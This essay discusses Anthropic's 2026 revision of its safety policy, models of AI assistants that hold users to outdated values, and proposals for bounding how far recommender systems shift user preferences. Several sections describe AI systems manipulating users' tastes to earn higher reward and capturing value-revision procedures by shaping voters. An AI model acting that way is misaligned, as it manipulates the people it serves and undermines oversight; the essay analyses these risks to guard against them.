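Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, has already released itself from a commitment about its later choices. It published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023. A later version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described the first as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. For instance, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that this implied pausing development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready.

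Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Under its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company will maintain its existing safeguards whatever other companies do, but many of the stricter measures for more capable models are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead but no strong argument yet that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

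The company's main reason was that the overall risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that it had often been unable to tell whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a single company to implement.

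By its own account, then, the company had learned something, like the saver who finds out that her old roof will last another ten years. But a company that had simply become less willing to bear the cost of a pause could have given the same reasons. The company said it dropped the commitment because of competition, which is also the pressure that such a commitment has to withstand, since competition is what would make a pause expensive. The company was also acting on a forecast, because it wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful rivals did not, had not yet arisen.

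Anthropic did not need anyone else's permission to change its policy. Under the 2026 version, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company created to represent the public interest. The public itself had no say, though it bears much of the risk. But the company had always called the policy a living document, and the old commitment was never unconditional. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones.

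Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They think a pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously and might have led governments to act, but they doubt that a report admitting to high risks would have the same effect. They also say that some people have lost trust in the company because it let them think the commitment was more binding than it was, and that other developers may now weaken their own policies. They argue that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

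They nevertheless conclude that admitting the constraints was better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow. They had already doubted that the company would pause. The old policy also gave it a reason not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, since doing so could trigger costly safeguards. The new policy requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months, although the company still largely assesses itself.

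That conclusion is reasonable, but it does not settle whether the company should have been able to release itself so easily. A commitment that its maker can rewrite at will is mostly a statement of what the maker currently intends. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July, the ninth version in less than three years. In April the company had clarified on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but this clarification attaches no penalty to continuing.

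Later in April, the company gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The company could go further and require the Trust's consent before weakening a commitment, or delay any weakening by some months. Either measure would make it harder to abandon a commitment under pressure, but would not solve the problem of careless competitors, which the company cannot solve alone.

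### Assistants that hold users to their old values

A *value specification* is the written or trained statement of what an AI system should aim for and respect. Anthropic publishes one for Claude, which it calls a constitution, and OpenAI publishes the Model Spec. Both companies have revised their documents, so neither is locked in. However, a system that learns its users' values can still hold those users back if it learns too slowly.

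*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. The assistant estimates its user's values from a running average of the past. As circumstances change, so do the values that suit them best. The user moves towards those values as she learns from experience, but the assistant pulls her back towards its old estimate.

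Three speeds matter, each measured as the share of a gap that closes in one step. The user's learning closes the gap between her values and the ones that suit her circumstances. The assistant's pull closes the gap between her values and its estimate of them, by moving her. Its updating closes the same gap by moving the estimate. If circumstances change steadily and other people do not influence her, she ends up behind them by this number of steps:

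(1 + pull ÷ updating) ÷ learning

With the model's usual learning speed of 0.05, she would be 20 steps behind even without an assistant.

| Pull | Updating | Steps the user is behind | Steps the assistant is behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 25 | 27.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 130 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 45 | 47.5 |

Tomašev and colleagues prove that in this setting a stronger pull always makes the user and her assistant worse off together. Faster updating offsets much, but not all, of the harm. In simulations with sudden changes in circumstances, populations took far longer to recover when the pull was above 0.25 and the updating speed was below 0.1.

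The user may not notice a problem. When the updating speed is 0.1, the assistant's estimate is 10 steps behind her values, whether she is 40 or 120 steps behind her circumstances. People in the model stop using an assistant if it seems out of step with them, but a stronger pull doesn't widen the gap between its estimate and their values, so it gives them no extra reason to stop. The saver's lock hid its own error in a similar way.

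These results rely on defining utility as the fit between a person's values and her circumstances, so the model counts neither earlier nor later preferences for their own sake. If cruelty became the most rewarding attitude in some society, a user who resisted it would be worse off under the model. Tomašev and colleagues disclaim any such ethical conclusion and accept that resistance may sometimes be morally necessary. The model is good evidence against relying on an outdated estimate of what users value, but we can't use it to decide whether an AI system should keep a principle that its users have abandoned.

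### Assistants that change what their users want

An AI system that follows later preferences has the opposite fault, because it may be able to change those preferences. Suppose a viewer values an evening of documentaries at 6 and one of short clips at 4. After months of clips, she would value clips at 9 and documentaries at 3. A system rewarded for her satisfaction at that point will show her clips, because changing her tastes brings a reward of 9 instead of the 6 it would get by serving her current ones.

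Carroll and colleagues formalised this problem in 2024. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, explain that Carroll's model treats a person's preferences as part of the situation that the system's actions can alter. In this model, different training methods favour the person's preferences at different times. A system that learns by watching what she does favours her early preferences, while one trained on her ratings favours the preferences she has after dealing with it, which it may have influenced.

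Carroll and colleagues also considered a cautious rule, under which a system may take an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the viewer might have. If she would otherwise keep watching documentaries, the rule forbids switching her to clips, because her original preferences rank clips lower. The rule resembles the standard of improvement for every self, except that doing nothing is always acceptable. Kanwal and Tran object that in practice it would often recommend doing nothing.

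Their own proposal includes a limit on how far a system may shift its users' preferences. The designer compares the preferences a user is expected to have under the system with those she would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. The gap may not exceed one limit at any time, and the sum of the gaps over the whole period may not exceed another. If the system lowers the viewer's value for documentaries from 6 to 5 and it stays there, the gap is 1 every week. If the limit on the sum is 10, the system reaches it after ten weeks, so even a small change uses up much of that limit if it lasts.

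The choice of baseline largely determines which systems pass. For a teaching system, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing it with a human tutor, who is supposed to change what pupils care about. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. That baseline would restrict a system that helped a gambler stop as much as one that drew him in further. The formula also compares average preferences, so a system equally likely to push someone to either of two extremes might pass.

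Kanwal and Tran therefore add other conditions. The system should not worsen the factual errors behind a person's preferences, and it should preserve her options if it is unsure what she wants. She should also endorse the outcome at the end. That last condition gives little protection on its own, since the viewer who has come to love clips would endorse them.

Updating an assistant quickly keeps it from becoming outdated, but can also make manipulation easier. The assistant will follow its user's new preferences when she has learned something, but also when it has changed her tastes itself. Tomašev's model leaves out this danger because its assistants have no reason to prefer one set of user values to another. A better assistant would be slower to accept changes it had caused, but it would first have to work out why she had changed her mind, which was also difficult for Odysseus's crew.

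### Fixing content, a procedure or nothing

Finnveden and colleagues describe goals that AI systems could preserve, such as enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, ensuring reverence for a particular religion, or making sure that people make future decisions democratically. Unlike the first two, the third goal fixes a procedure for making later choices rather than their content.

Anyone who fixes content needs to be confident that present values are right and to expect that later people may abandon them. The rule about religion counts only the founders' preferences. The weapons ban has a better defence, because it protects people whom later decision-makers might kill, and its supporters do not need to predict what those people will value.

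A fixed procedure for revising a value specification could set out who may change the specification, whose consent they need and how much notice they must give. Fixing such a procedure relies on the expectation that later people will find mistakes and that somebody will try to take control of the revisions. This approach counts the preferences of everyone who has a say under the procedure. Like a constitution, the procedure should be hard to change but still open to amendment.

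Suppose a good specification of an AI system's values is worth 10 and a bad one is worth nothing. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the values we would fix today are bad, fixing them is worth 7 on average. A procedure that corrected every mistake, but had a 10 per cent chance of being captured by someone who would impose bad values, would be worth 9. If we fixed neither the values nor a procedure, the chance of capture might be 40 per cent, and the average would be 6. These numbers are invented, and real procedures miss some mistakes, but the case for a procedure depends on how well it resists capture. In this example, a procedure that was more than 30 per cent likely to be captured would be worse than fixing today's values.

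AI systems could capture a procedure for revising AI values without anyone breaking its rules. If voters rely on assistants that have shaped their preferences, the result may reflect the assistants' influence but be mistaken for the voters' own judgement. The procedure therefore needs some limit on how AI systems may influence participants, even though it is hard to choose a baseline for judging that influence.

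If nothing is fixed in advance, whoever has control at the time makes each decision. This is acceptable for most of what an assistant learns about its user, such as her taste in music, because mistakes are easy to reverse and affect mainly her. Leaving values open in this way is much riskier for AI systems that an army or police force relies on. Anyone who could secretly change those systems' values might use the systems to prevent all later revisions, so a ban on secret changes is one substantive rule worth fixing along with the procedure for revising values.
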